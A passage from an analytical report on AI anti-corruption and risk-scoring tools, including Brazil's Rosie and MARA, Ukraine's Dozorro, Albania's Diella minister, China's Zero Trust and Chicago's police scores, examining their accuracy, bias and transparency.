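Cuducos and Córdova also report that deputies' spending on meals fell by about 10% after Rosie was introduced. This figure comes from the group's own research, and they mention no comparison with spending that Rosie didn't check. Deputies may have become more careful, or spending may have fallen for some other reason.

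### Does it miss the large corruption?

In the VICE article, Rosie's founders gave the median value of the suspicious claims as about seven dollars. Cuducos and Córdova accepted that the project covers a small part of public spending. Brazil has had far larger scandals, and a critic might ask why anyone should build a program to look for such small claims.

The group replied that lasting change has to include what it called "the long tail of corruption", the many small abuses that nobody had been able to pursue at scale. Its own figures don't show that these abuses add up to much money. Musskopf's figure of 800,600 euros covers claims since 2009, which is less than 90,000 euros a year, and includes claims that may have been proper. The stronger defence is that small breaches are easy to check and understand, and that voters may care about a politician's honesty even when the sum is small.

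The allowance can also hide larger frauds. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that in December 2025 federal police searched for evidence that deputies had used shell companies to divert money from the allowance through fictitious or irregular rental contracts. Officers found 430,000 reais in cash at one deputy's official residence. That is more than the value of the volunteers' 629 complaints combined, although nobody has shown that the cash came from the allowance. The deputies deny wrongdoing. Congresso em Foco reported that police had searched for evidence against aides of the same deputies in an earlier operation.

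Rosie could easily miss a scheme like this. A fictitious rental at a normal price from a properly registered company would pass its checks. A Supreme Court justice helped the police by lifting the secrecy of the deputies' bank accounts. Civic groups don't have that power, but they can visit addresses. Operação Política Supervisionada, the other project that Odilla and Veloso studied, began in 2013 with YouTube videos by a salesman, who asked volunteers to visit and photograph the offices of companies that politicians had hired. The group later added bots but still relies on people to judge the findings. The group says it has saved 6.2 million reais of public money.

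Brazil's tax authority can go much further than Rosie because it has access to protected records. Its program ContÁgil maps links between people and companies using account books, invoices and other databases, and can do in an hour what would take an inspector a week. Investigators used it in Operation Car Wash, the country's best-known corruption inquiry, to connect politicians and businessmen with intermediaries and shell companies. Rosie flags expenses as small as a seven-dollar lunch partly because it relies on public data.

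### Why Rosie fell silent

Although the software needed little maintenance, the people who built it still had to earn a living. One founder told Odilla and Mattoni that he had wanted "to have 100 people working on it". In February 2018 the founders began handing the project over to Open Knowledge Brasil, part of an international network that campaigns for open data. Within four years of Rosie's creation, the whole original team had left.

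Volunteers didn't fill the gap. More than 600 people had joined the project's chat group and 102 had contributed on the code site GitHub, but most who helped left after a few days. Some wanted a line for their CV, and others couldn't program in Python, the language Rosie used. An early rule that everyone must write in English may have put off more people. Twitter followers also lost interest as politicians stopped replying to the posts.

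In March 2021 Rosie stopped running because the server had too little memory, and nobody identified the problem for five months. It stopped posting again on 10 November 2022. Three followers asked the account whether it was all right, but posting had not resumed by June 2023.

The project also depended on Twitter, a company it didn't control. *(Public) Attention is all you need* (Reis and France, 2025) reports that Twitter once temporarily blocked Rosie's account. Access to data seems to have been a smaller problem, and the Chamber worked with the group to standardise its files. In April 2026, the project's documentation still described the Twitter account as active but noted that Rosie and Jarbas receive fewer updates than before. For anyone looking for an active community, it recommended Querido Diário, a project that tries to make information from Brazil's municipalities easier to use.

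Rosie lasted longer than most anti-corruption technologies. Research cited in Odilla's *The Digitalisation of Anti-Corruption in Brazil* found that most disappear soon after launch. Drawing partly on Brazilian experiments, the book also argues that mobilising people matters more than the app they use.

### A survey of 31 Brazilian tools

Fernanda Odilla, a former journalist who studies corruption at the University of Bologna, had earlier surveyed 31 AI tools used against corruption in Brazil in 2020. Government agencies had built 23 of them, citizens had built seven, and one, a police tool, came from IBM. Odilla used official documents, public-records requests, the developers' own files and 13 interviews with experts and developers. The list isn't exhaustive, and developers may have judged their own work too favorably, but the survey compares many tools that other researchers had discussed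 only one at a time.

The civic tools struggled to grow because they depended on open data, meaning government records that software can read. Their makers could check deputies' expenses or school building sites only as far as agencies published usable records. One civic site that tracks prosecutors' pay found that many states hardly disclose it. The tools also needed public attention, but their posts drew fewer readers than the makers had hoped.

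Government tools had protected data and salaried staff, but outsiders could learn little about how they worked. When Odilla asked the federal police about AI, they replied that they had no contract for using it against corruption. Odilla appealed, including links to public reports of three such tools, and the police gave incomplete answers. The audit court of Rio de Janeiro state refused to give even general information about Iris, a program that uses street-level photographs to estimate whether a company bidding for public work really exists.

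Keeping a tool's rules secret makes its checks harder to avoid, as with Flock's audit tool. But Rosie still produced thousands of flags with public code, and an agency could publish its error rates without publishing its rules. Some government tools make many errors. Alice, which reads tender notices every day and emails auditors about suspicious ones, had an accuracy of 88% in tests and 74% in a later audit. Auditors complained that it flooded their inboxes, but its warnings also led officials to suspend two tenders for a construction project in the state of Goiás.

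None of the 31 tools made decisions without a person, and developers often gave this as their reason for not worrying about bias. That reason is weak if the people who act on a score don't know what it measures.

### MARA, which learned from punishments

MARA, the program that scored individual officials, shows the problem clearly. A civil servant at the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the federal government's internal anti-corruption agency, developed it in 2014 and 2015 as a master's project. His department had too few staff for its work, which included background checks on people nominated for senior posts. In *Unfairness in AI Anti-Corruption Tools*, Odilla (2024) reconstructed how MARA works from dissertations, reports and conversations with civil servants, but could not examine the current code.

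The creator trained the program on records of officials the government had dismissed for corruption, which is an administrative punishment, not a criminal conviction. He labelled these officials "corrupt" and everyone else "noncorrupt", including people who had been fined or suspended. The program then looked for characteristics that separated the two groups, such as salary, past positions, company ownership and political party membership. The first version used 32 characteristics. The creator left out sex, age and education.

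If officials who have taken no bribes are never dismissed for corruption, then in any group of officials

share dismissed = share corrupt × share of the corrupt who are caught and dismissed

MARA is trained on dismissals, which depend on both how common corruption is and how often investigators catch it. For example, if 2% of officials in one agency are corrupt and investigators catch half of them, the agency dismisses 1% of its staff. If 4% are corrupt in another agency but investigators catch only one in ten, that agency dismisses 0.4%. A program trained on these dismissals would rate people in the first agency as two and a half times as risky, although corruption is twice as common in the second.

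Brazil's records can be distorted in this way. Federal officials investigate their own colleagues, many of them reluctantly, and Odilla found that the number of punishments varies greatly between agencies. The social-security service punishes many people, but its staff are also highly exposed to bribes, so its numbers could reflect strict enforcement, frequent corruption or both. Odilla concludes that MARA seems to predict the risk of being punished for corruption, which isn't the same as being corrupt. The program also used its own results in later training, so it could reinforce early mistakes.

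Using party membership makes the political bias that Köbis and colleagues feared more likely. An honest official would get a higher risk score for joining a party, even if the link between membership and corruption arose only because investigators look harder at political appointees. But the human judgements MARA was supposed to improve on weren't neutral either. At one CGU meeting, somebody wanted to give a factor more weight "Because my boss said so", and nobody objected.

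In published tests, MARA classified about 83% of people correctly, identified 85% of those labelled corrupt, and was correct in 81% of its positive predictions. These figures fit together only if about half of the people tested had been dismissed. In a similar model for officials of Brazil's Federal District, Vasconcelos (2021) had one positive case for every 707 people. At that base rate, fewer than one in a hundred flags from a tool with MARA's error rates would be correct.

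A person involved in the project told Odilla that a high score never started a disciplinary case by itself. It might lead the agency, the CGU, to ask for an official's declaration of assets. Staff kept the scores out of written reports because readers could misunderstand them, which also left officials with no document to challenge if the program was wrong about them.

It is unclear whether anyone still uses MARA. Some of the civil servants Odilla interviewed thought legal restrictions had prevented its daily use, while others worried the agency was running it in secret. Reis and France say the CGU uses it now, but their source is Odilla, who couldn't establish this.

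MARA also inspired other tools. Another CGU employee built a program that estimates the risk of public contracts and trained it on companies the government had punished. Lima and Andrade, in *Fairness in Risk Estimation of Brazilian Public Contracts*, tested models of this kind and found them unfair because they gave higher risk scores to new companies and to companies whose owners had received Bolsa Família, a cash benefit for poor families. Fraudsters do register shell companies in poor people's names, so an owner's past benefits are of some use in detecting fraud. But an honest person who leaves poverty by starting a business faces more inspections than a richer competitor.

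In 2020 a team working for several members of Congress built Laranjômetro, a program that looked for women whom parties had registered as sham candidates to meet a legal quota. The team disclosed that the program selected Black, younger and less educated women more often than their share of actual sham candidates justified, and tried to correct for this. It also gave journalists a list of 50 names to check. The journalists contacted 20 of the women and confirmed that three were sham candidates.

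## Public contracts in Ukraine and Albania

One rigged building or software contract can cost the public millions of dollars, compared with a few dollars for a deputy's inflated lunch. Much of the effort to use AI against corruption has therefore gone into public procurement, the state's buying of goods, works and services. Ukraine publishes its tenders, or invitations to bid for a contract, on a platform called Prozorro, and a civic project called Dozorro uses AI to pick out suspicious ones. Albania's government presented an AI system named Diella as a cabinet minister who would take charge of public tenders.

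### Signs of a rigged tender

In a simple tender, a public buyer describes what it needs and sets a maximum price. Firms submit bids, and the lowest bid that meets the requirements wins. Rigging often leaves signs in the data, called red flags, which justify a closer look but are not proof by themselves.

| Red flag | What may be behind it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only one firm bids | The buyer wrote the requirements to suit that firm | Few firms sell the product |
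| The buyer disqualifies cheaper bids | The buyer wants a favoured firm to win and searches its rivals' papers for faults | The cheaper firms left out a document that matters |
| Bids move together | The firms agreed who would win, and the others bid slightly more for show | The firms share a supplier, so their costs rise and fall together |

Suppose three firms bid to supply a school with desks, for 80,000, 90,000 and 99,000 hryvnias. The school rejects the lowest bid over a missing signature and the next over a problem with a certificate, and pays 99,000. Both reasons may be valid. But if the school has rejected every cheaper bid in ten tenders, and the same firm has won all ten, coincidence is hard to believe. The main reason to use software is that someone reading one tender at a time would miss this pattern.

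Ukraine also has far too many tenders for people to read. According to *The potential use of AI in public procurement processes in CEE*, an article by the law firm CMS, buyers publish 3,000 to 5,000 new ones on the Prozorro platform every day. Transparency International Ukraine managed the platform's creation, handed it over to a state-owned enterprise, and then founded Dozorro to monitor how buyers use it.

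### Fixed rules and how to get around them

On 30 October 2018, Ukraine's State Audit Service began checking Prozorro tenders automatically against 35 risk indicators. The indicators include missing digital signatures, missed deadlines for reviewing bids and an unusually large number of lots in one tender. Auditors are more likely to examine tenders that set off more indicators.

Anyone who knows the rules for flagging tenders can plan around them. If a rule flags tenders with too many lots, a buyer can split the tender in two. If a rule flags tenders with one bidder, the favoured firm can ask a friendly company to submit a higher bid. The tender then avoids the flag and looks competitive, but it is as rigged as before. CMS reports that fraudsters adapted easily to the official indicators.

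In Transparency International Ukraine's *DOZORRO artificial intelligence to find violations in ProZorro* (2018), Volodymyr Flionts, who developed Dozorro's software, argued that corrupt officials have a special interest in finding loopholes. He said his system would therefore have no fixed formula for them to study.

### What the software learned from experts

In July 2018 the team sent about 3,500 tenders to 20 experts and asked them only whether each tender had any risks. To keep the judgments objective, the team hid the sums and the buyers' names. It then fed the answers into a machine-learning program, which looked for combinations of tender features that went with a "yes". The program's score for a new tender is in effect an estimate of how likely an expert is to find it risky.

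Civic groups in Dozorro's network receive and check the suspicious tenders. The program keeps whatever led to correct suspicions and discards whatever led to incorrect ones.

The experts' judgments are better examples to learn from than the dismissals that Brazil's MARA used, because the experts judged the tenders directly and didn't know who the buyers were, so they couldn't favour or punish particular ones. But nobody knew which of the 3,500 tenders were corrupt, so the program could also learn to miss what the experts missed, and checking only the tenders it flags wouldn't reveal those cases.

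Flionts said the system would adjust automatically once experts and activists saw new tricks. That makes it harder to game than a published list, but people still have to notice new tricks first.

It is also hard to tell an accused buyer exactly what triggered a learned score. Dozorro reduces this problem by requiring people to name the offence, so the buyer can answer a specific charge. Open Contracting Partnership's *How do you build a network of citizen corruption fighters* explains that when activists register a case, they choose the violation from a standard catalogue, which procurement experts wrote with state authorities.

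### How good were the results?

Dozorro's team presented a test version of its algorithm in November 2018. With it, the team had found 26% more tenders with an unfounded choice of winner, 37% more with groundless disqualifications and 298% more with collusion between bidders. The large gain for collusion is plausible, since colluding bids look normal until somebody compares many of them.

Without the starting numbers, though, 298% more could mean a rise from 5 cases to 20 or from 500 to 1,990. The percentages also leave out false positives. The announcement has the heading "90% Accuracy", with no explanation of how accuracy was measured. If one tender in ten were risky, a program that never flagged anything would also be 90% accurate. If the software wrongly flagged even 5% of 4,000 lawful tenders a day, activists would have 200 false leads to check daily. The developers claimed only that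 the tool would make experts more efficient, and said no software would ever do better than experts.

### What happened to the complaints

Dozorro combines software with complaints from bidders. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, a firm that feels cheated can leave structured feedback about a tender, a buyer or another bidder. The accused party can reply and correct the problem. If it doesn't, an expert may investigate. This feedback is probably as useful as the algorithm because losing bidders know the market and have a strong motive to read the tender documents closely, though some will complain only because they lost.

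Like Rosie's volunteers in Brazil, the activists can't punish anybody, so they send their findings to auditors and the police. In slides from 2019 or later, Transparency International Ukraine counted more than 35,000 appeals to supervisory bodies, 3,700 "wins" and 48 criminal proceedings. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, and about one in 700 led to a criminal case. The small number of prosecutions isn't necessarily a failure, because many breaches of procurement rules aren't crimes and some cases may require only cancelling a bad tender. The totals cover all of Dozorro's work, so they don't show how many of these cases the AI found.

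The project may have had more effect through the state. Transparency International Ukraine says its campaign for risk-based monitoring of tenders led to the State Audit Service's pilot in 2018 and a change in the law in 2019. Civic groups in Moldova and Poland have also adopted its tools.

Dozorro also kept some fixed rules. Nestulia (2024), of Transparency International Ukraine, lists 34 risk indicators "in pilot mode" alongside the machine learning. This seems sensible, because a rule everyone understands is easier to defend in a complaint, and careless or hurried buyers will still break it.

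### War and missing data

Dozorro can only examine what the state publishes. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine let many buyers sign contracts without holding a tender. That October, it brought back competition for most larger purchases. Much military buying remained out of public view.

In January 2023 a Ukrainian journalist revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias an egg for soldiers' food, more than twice the price in shops. The ministry blamed a technical mistake. The contract wasn't public, so no program that reads Prozorro could have flagged it. Secrecy is much harder to justify for food than for weapons, where it has an obvious military purpose. Parliament soon passed a law that made the ministry disclose more of its prices.

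### What Diella does

Diella, whose name means "sun" in Albanian, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Anliker reported in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung that it answered citizens' questions and guided them through online services, and later gained a speaking avatar of a woman in traditional dress. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with Microsoft. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that it also uses technology from OpenAI.

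On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the world's first virtual minister and promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Fortune (2025) reported that the government showed the avatar addressing parliament a week later. A person remained legally in charge. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril quotes a decree of 19 September that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry.

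Diella's ministerial title greatly overstated what the software did. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described Diella as still technically a chatbot and cited an IT expert who said there was no public evidence of it making decisions by itself. In January 2026, *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, by the New York Times reporter Jakes, found that Diella helped people apply for government services online. It was to begin summarising bids "soon", so that officials could judge which bidder was best qualified.

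*Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, says that Diella will also help draft the description of what the government needs, the criteria for bidders and the price limits, and will check that bidders' documents are complete and valid. A human procurement expert will review its recommendations at each stage, and the system will record how each decision was made.

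In October 2026, more than a year after Diella's appointment, the economy minister said that AI would enter procurement that autumn, according to Abc News Albania's *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reported that on 17 November Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement in which AI would analyse risks. 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* described Diella as overseeing the process, and its *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* added that a second assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join.

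### The investigation of AKSHI

AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister and runs e-Albania, public databases and many other state IT systems. In December 2025 a special court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials, at the request of SPAK, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecution office.

By August 2026 SPAK had investigated 19 AKSHI procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about 59 million euros, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that officials and a criminal group chose winners in advance and inflated the contracts' value, and that the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. They suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death over his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

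IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors had charged but not yet indicted the agency's director, her deputy and two technology company owners. No court has yet tested the allegations. French police arrested one businessman in the case in July, and Albanian police arrested another, the last suspect at large, on 26 August. A first court approved the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets, but an appeals court later rejected part of the prosecutors' requests.

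Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, but the case is still relevant because AKSHI controls the system. Three months before the arrests, Kayser-Bril warned that a secret system choosing bids could make collusion safer, since officials could alter the code or the training data to favour a firm "without leaving a trace". Transparency International calls this "corrupt AI". There is no evidence that anyone has tampered with Diella in this way.

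The allegations also show how little a program that ranks bids could have done at AKSHI. It would analyze the documents that firms submit, and those may look normal even if somebody has threatened a competitor into dropping a complaint.

In a smaller dispute over the avatar, the actor Anila Bisha is suing for a million euros. She says she agreed to lend her face and voice to the e-Albania chatbot for one year, and learned from a live broadcast that they were being used for a minister. The government says her claim has no basis.

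### The government's case

Rama argues that it is hard to be fair in a small country where, he says, everyone is related. An official who must choose between a cousin's firm and a stranger's is under pressure that doesn't affect software. Diella may already have helped reduce petty corruption, since people who apply online no longer need to bribe a clerk for a document or an appointment. The chatbot deserves only some of the credit, because the e-Albania portal came first. Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, notes that the portal was already credited with offering 95% of public services.

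The government is also gradually moving tenders to a central purchasing body. Rama says this means ministers no longer have a direct connection with them (Scan TV's *OBP, a major leap forward for transparency and efficiency in tenders*). The body says it ran about 1,000 procedures for 216 institutions in its first 21 months and saved 35.5 million euros. If it measures savings as the gap between the price ceiling and the final price, as buyers often do, inflated ceilings would increase the reported savings. The United Nations agency UNOPS has agreed to give the body six months of technical help, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Rama also cites an assessment by SIGMA, a joint initiative of the OECD and the European Union, that put Albania well ahead of its neighbours on procurement (Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region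 to modernize public procurement*).

The investigation reflects well on the state, because few countries where corruption is common would let prosecutors put the makers of the prime minister's favourite project under house arrest. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told Jakes that the government had not interfered with the investigation.

Jakes reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella, the AI minister, with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, but Diella had not yet started assessing bids at the time. Preventing corruption can have measurable effects, though Jakes writes that nobody can measure Diella's because its job is to prevent corruption, not to detect it. Once Diella handles tenders, researchers could compare the number of bidders and the prices paid before and after.

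### What outsiders can check

Anyone can analyse Prozorro's data with a free tool that requires no registration or licence. Ukraine's advantage is that outsiders can check the AI's results, even though Dozorro's scoring model is hard to inspect. They can open a tender that it flagged and decide for themselves whether the suspicion makes sense, and they can search the same records for tenders that it missed.

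Albania also runs its tenders online, so outsiders can see some of the process, but they can't examine Diella, the part the government asks them to trust. Rama says Diella will be auditable and traceable at every step, but in August 2026 the government had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. Who may do the auditing matters a great deal, because if only AKSHI can read the records, the agency under investigation will be checking its own system.

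It is also unclear how much the human reviewers will do. In a speech published on the Albanian Government's website, Rama said that a very high percentage of the procurement workflow would no longer involve human intervention. This is consistent with human review at every stage only if the reviewers mostly approve what the software proposes.

Diella's mistakes could also do more harm than Dozorro's. A false flag from Dozorro wastes a few hours of an activist's time and may annoy an honest buyer. A wrong recommendation from Diella could deny an honest firm the contract, and the firm would then need to appeal. Prosecutors say competitors of the AKSHI group were too frightened to do that.

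Secret contracts are a problem in both countries. Some of the suspect AKSHI procedures were state secrets, so a Ukrainian-style civic platform in Albania could not have flagged them.

The Albanian government could let others test its promise without publishing the code. It could release each recommendation with the reviewer's changes once a contract is signed, and let an independent auditor resubmit old bids with the firms' names swapped. If a different bid then came first, the firms' names would be affecting the result. An auditor could run the same test on Dozorro by swapping the buyers' names.

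## Governments that score their own officials, in China and Chicago

Albania's Diella is supposed to judge bids, but other governments have used software to estimate which of their own staff are likely to break the rules. In China, a system called Zero Trust examined officials' savings, property and purchases for signs of corruption. In Chicago, the police scored residents for their risk of shooting somebody or being shot, and researchers scored police officers for their risk of misconduct.

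### How Zero Trust worked

The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed Zero Trust with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019), an article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The article draws on researchers and officials who worked with the system, most of them anonymous.

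Zero Trust could search more than 150 protected central and local government databases. It mapped each official's family and friends and looked for unusual events, such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in a relative's name. It then calculated the chance that the event involved corruption, and alerted the authorities if the result exceeded a set level. Some officials might invent data, but the system could compare several sources. If a county had received money for a village road, for example, satellite images could help show whether anyone had built it.

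Party discipline officials had spent many hours labelling unusual entries in old data to train the system, so it probably inherited their blind spots, as Brazil's MARA program did.

One researcher told Chen that the system was "not very good at explaining" how it reached a conclusion. Suppose a land official's sister buys a flat two months after he approves a housing development. The money may have come from a bribe or an inheritance. If investigators receive only a high probability of corruption, they have to search the records for what raised it, and the official can't defend himself until they find it.

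Between 2012 and early 2019, Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials for offences such as embezzlement, abuse of power and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. A discipline official in Hunan province said the aim was to "save" people at an early stage of corruption, and that staff verified each result before acting on it.

It is hard to tell whether 8,721 is a lot. The Party and the state had disciplined an estimated 1.4 million people nationwide since 2012, so the system accounted for about 0.6% of the total while covering about 1% of the country's territory. The comparison is rough, because the places it covered were mostly poor and remote, and their inspectors must also have caught people without its help. But the comparison doesn't suggest that Zero Trust transformed enforcement there. Chen's article also doesn't give the number of flagged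 officials whom investigators cleared, so readers can't check the researcher's remark that the system was right "in most cases".

### Why some counties switched it off

The experiment covered only 30 counties and cities, far from the centres of power. One researcher said this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats. Even so, three local governments in Hunan decommissioned the system, and those that kept it were under great pressure. In Xiushui, a county in Jiangxi province, no official willingly supplied the data, though a discipline official said they usually complied "with a bit of pressure".

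The suggestion in the article's headline that Zero Trust may have been too efficient comes from people who worked on the system. They had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that the software was unreliable or created too much work. The explanation is plausible if officials had something to hide, but none of the local governments answered Chen's questions.

Some officials also objected that no law or regulation authorised a computer to search sensitive databases. This may have been an excuse, but it was reasonable, because the system examined the purchases of relatives and friends who had never taken a government job.

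### Newer systems in Chinese provinces and cities

China's leaders have since pushed for more such tools. In January 2025 President Xi Jinping called for a larger anti-corruption toolbox. A year later, eight government agencies issued guidelines on using AI to find irregularities in public tenders, according to Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

Pressure from above seems to have helped get departments to share data. Chongqing Daily (2024) described a platform that Fengjie county set up in 2021 to check village finances and welfare payments. Its biggest difficulty was that departments didn't share their records. When the county built a new system two years later, the discipline commission told departments that they had to open their databases and could not treat the data as their own.

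China still has no single national system for catching corrupt officials with AI, according to *用AI查贪官* ("Using AI to Catch Corrupt Officials") by the Chinese commentator 马江博说趋势 (2026). Provinces and cities build their own, and most of these systems compare records using rules that people have written. Zhejiang province turned the methods from more than 1,000 past cases into over 300 rules. Large language models mostly help with guidance and paperwork.

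Results from rule-based systems are much easier to explain than Zero Trust's. In Ningbo, Zhejiang, one system flagged a village official who had collected more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefits while the village was paying him from public funds. Each department's records looked proper until the system compared them. In Wuhan, another system found that a building company with only a few employees and no construction crew had won repair work on 116 housing estates. In both cases, an investigator could see at once what was wrong.

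The published results vary widely:

| Place | What the system flagged | Leads on possible wrongdoing | Leads per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang, up to August 2025 | 198,000 "red" alerts | 59,000 | 30 |
| Wuhan, housing repair funds, August to October 2026 | 260 alerts | 65 | 25 |
| Jingmen, Hubei province | Over 3,900 suspicious entries | 85 | 2 |

The first two rows come from 马江博说趋势, who relied on the discipline inspectors' own newspaper. The third comes from *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of an essay by the Chinese writer Lü Jingsheng. Zhejiang says that 73% of its red alerts proved correct. That would be about 145,000 alerts, more than twice the number that became leads, so many "correct" alerts probably concerned mistakes or missing paperwork rather than corruption. Jingmen's 2% may still be worthwhile if an inspector can check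 an entry in a few minutes. All these numbers come from the bodies that run the systems, and they don't cover what happened to people flagged by mistake.

Tenders are a main target. In Jiangshan, also in Zhejiang, AI compared the scores of 26 firms that had bid for a city lighting project and found that the winner's was abnormally high. Investigators traced the result to an official who had taken bribes and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison. *AI正在帮忙抓贪官 大数据揭示腐败线索* (2026) ("AI Is Helping to Catch Corrupt Officials"), an article on the news site China.com, reports that a model in the city of Hefei has examined more than 200,000 bid documents and helped police with 324 cases of collusion. Investigators have also used AI, big data or blockchain analysis in cases against senior people, including a department head at the national securities regulator who had accepted 2,000 units of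 the cryptocurrency ether.

### Could such a system serve a purge?

A leader could use even a perfectly accurate system to purge a rival's supporters. Suppose it correctly identifies 100 corrupt officials in a province, but investigators have time to pursue only 20. The leader could pick the 20 most loyal to the rival and remove them on true charges, while 80 equally corrupt officials keep their posts. Outsiders could detect the bias only by comparing the 20 with the full list of flagged officials, which the authorities hold.

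In China, the body that would choose the cases has an openly political mission. The regulations that implement the country's anti-corruption law, 国家监察委员会's *中华人民共和国监察法实施条例* (2021), require inspectors to uphold Xi's position as the core of the Party and provide for the state's inspectors to share offices with the Party's discipline bodies. At its August 2026 meeting, the top discipline commission combined fighting corruption with strengthening political oversight and enforcing discipline during leadership transitions, according to Xinhua's *China's top anti-graft body vows higher standards* (2026).

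At least one system measures politics directly. *科技赋能政治监督* (2026) ("Technology Strengthens Political Oversight"), an article in the discipline inspectors' newspaper 中国纪检监察报, describes an app in Chongqing that rates the "political ecology" of 255 Party committees. The app combines information from 27 agencies under six headings, which include political leadership and ideological guidance as well as the use of power. By August 2026 it had produced 323 warning notices. In the article's main example, a state-owned company had weak Party organisation and was at risk of losing public assets. An inspector anywhere could justify concern about the assets, but the concern about Party organisation is about the Party's control. Because the app uses a single index, it is difficult to tell which kind of concern lowered a committee's rating.

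There is also substantial evidence against the purge theory. Zero Trust operated far from the capital, and most of those it caught kept their jobs, so it was poorly suited to removing enemies. Many of the newer cases concern people with no national importance, such as the village official in Ningbo or the deputy head of a nursing home in Sichuan who fabricated care subsidies. The 1.4 million people disciplined are far too many to have all been Xi's rivals. The campaign did bring down powerful politicians, including the former security chief Zhou Yongkang, but Chen's article doesn't connect their cases with Zero Trust.

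In *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, the blogger Xiong defends Zhejiang's system by arguing that it constrains people with power and does not monitor ordinary citizens. This is partly right, since its alerts concern how officials use their authority. But checking benefits and contracts also requires data on the people who receive them, and other parts of the state can punish those people.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used a flag from one of these systems to remove a political opponent, but this is only weak reassurance because the press and the inspectors answer to the same Party. The main danger is that officials will choose which cases to pursue for political reasons, and AI gives them more cases to choose from.

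### Chicago's scores for residents

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began using a model to create the Strategic Subject List, a prediction of who would shoot somebody or be shot. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for the program and its successor.

The version the police tried in 2013 estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from two numbers. The first was how many people arrested with that person later became victims. The second was the number of indirect links to later victims, through somebody who had been arrested with both the person and the victim. Recent arrests counted for more. After reviewing the scores by hand, the police put 426 people on the list and gave their names to district commanders, with almost no guidance on what to do. Most commanders told officers to contact the people listed.

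Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put Into Practice*, evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They compared people on the list with others who had similar scores, arrest records and links to homicide victims but weren't on it. After a year, the listed people were no less likely to have been shot or killed. Monthly homicides in the city fell by about four after the list came out, but the researchers found similar drops when they pretended the list had started earlier, so the decline had begun before it.

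The model had picked out people in unusual danger. Three of the 426 people on its list, about 0.7%, were killed within a year, 233 times the rate among residents with no criminal record. But the other 423 survived the year, and the list included only three of the city's 405 homicide victims.

People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, though this number is shaky because it rests on nine arrests against five. Police told Saunders and colleagues that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, which likely explains the difference. Many of those officers were using a prediction about victims to look for offenders.

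The model improved in later versions. Its developers reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure includes arrests, officers who used the list to look for suspects may have helped make its predictions come true.

### What the city inspector found

By July 2018 the list had grown to 399,412 people, equivalent to about one in seven of the city's residents. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that the police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the offence. People who had been shot but had no arrests got no score, although the model was meant to identify people at risk of being shot.

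Bad data made the scores worse. The police didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The models also treated an arrest as proof of the offence, even if prosecutors had dropped the case or a court had acquitted the person. The scores helped to select people for a "custom notification", a visit from police and outreach workers. People who received one could face harsher charges if officers arrested them again.

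Officers misunderstood the list too. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people on it were gang members or associates, but the department had identified 16.3% as gang members in its data. Every officer could see the scores, and nobody monitored who looked at them. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had all received scores.

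Residents had little chance of finding this out. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, the Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the list only after a long legal battle. That version included people who had never been charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

In January 2019 the police replaced the list with the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. It sorted people into risk tiers and, unlike the list, did not use drug arrests or gang affiliation. The police stopped using the model on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant ran out. Officers continued the custom notification visits but chose people by other means.

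### Chicago's scores for police officers

Under a court-supervised agreement with the Illinois attorney general, the Chicago police must run a system that identifies officers at high risk of misconduct. The University of Chicago Crime Lab has helped build it. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, used the department's data to test how well misconduct can be predicted.

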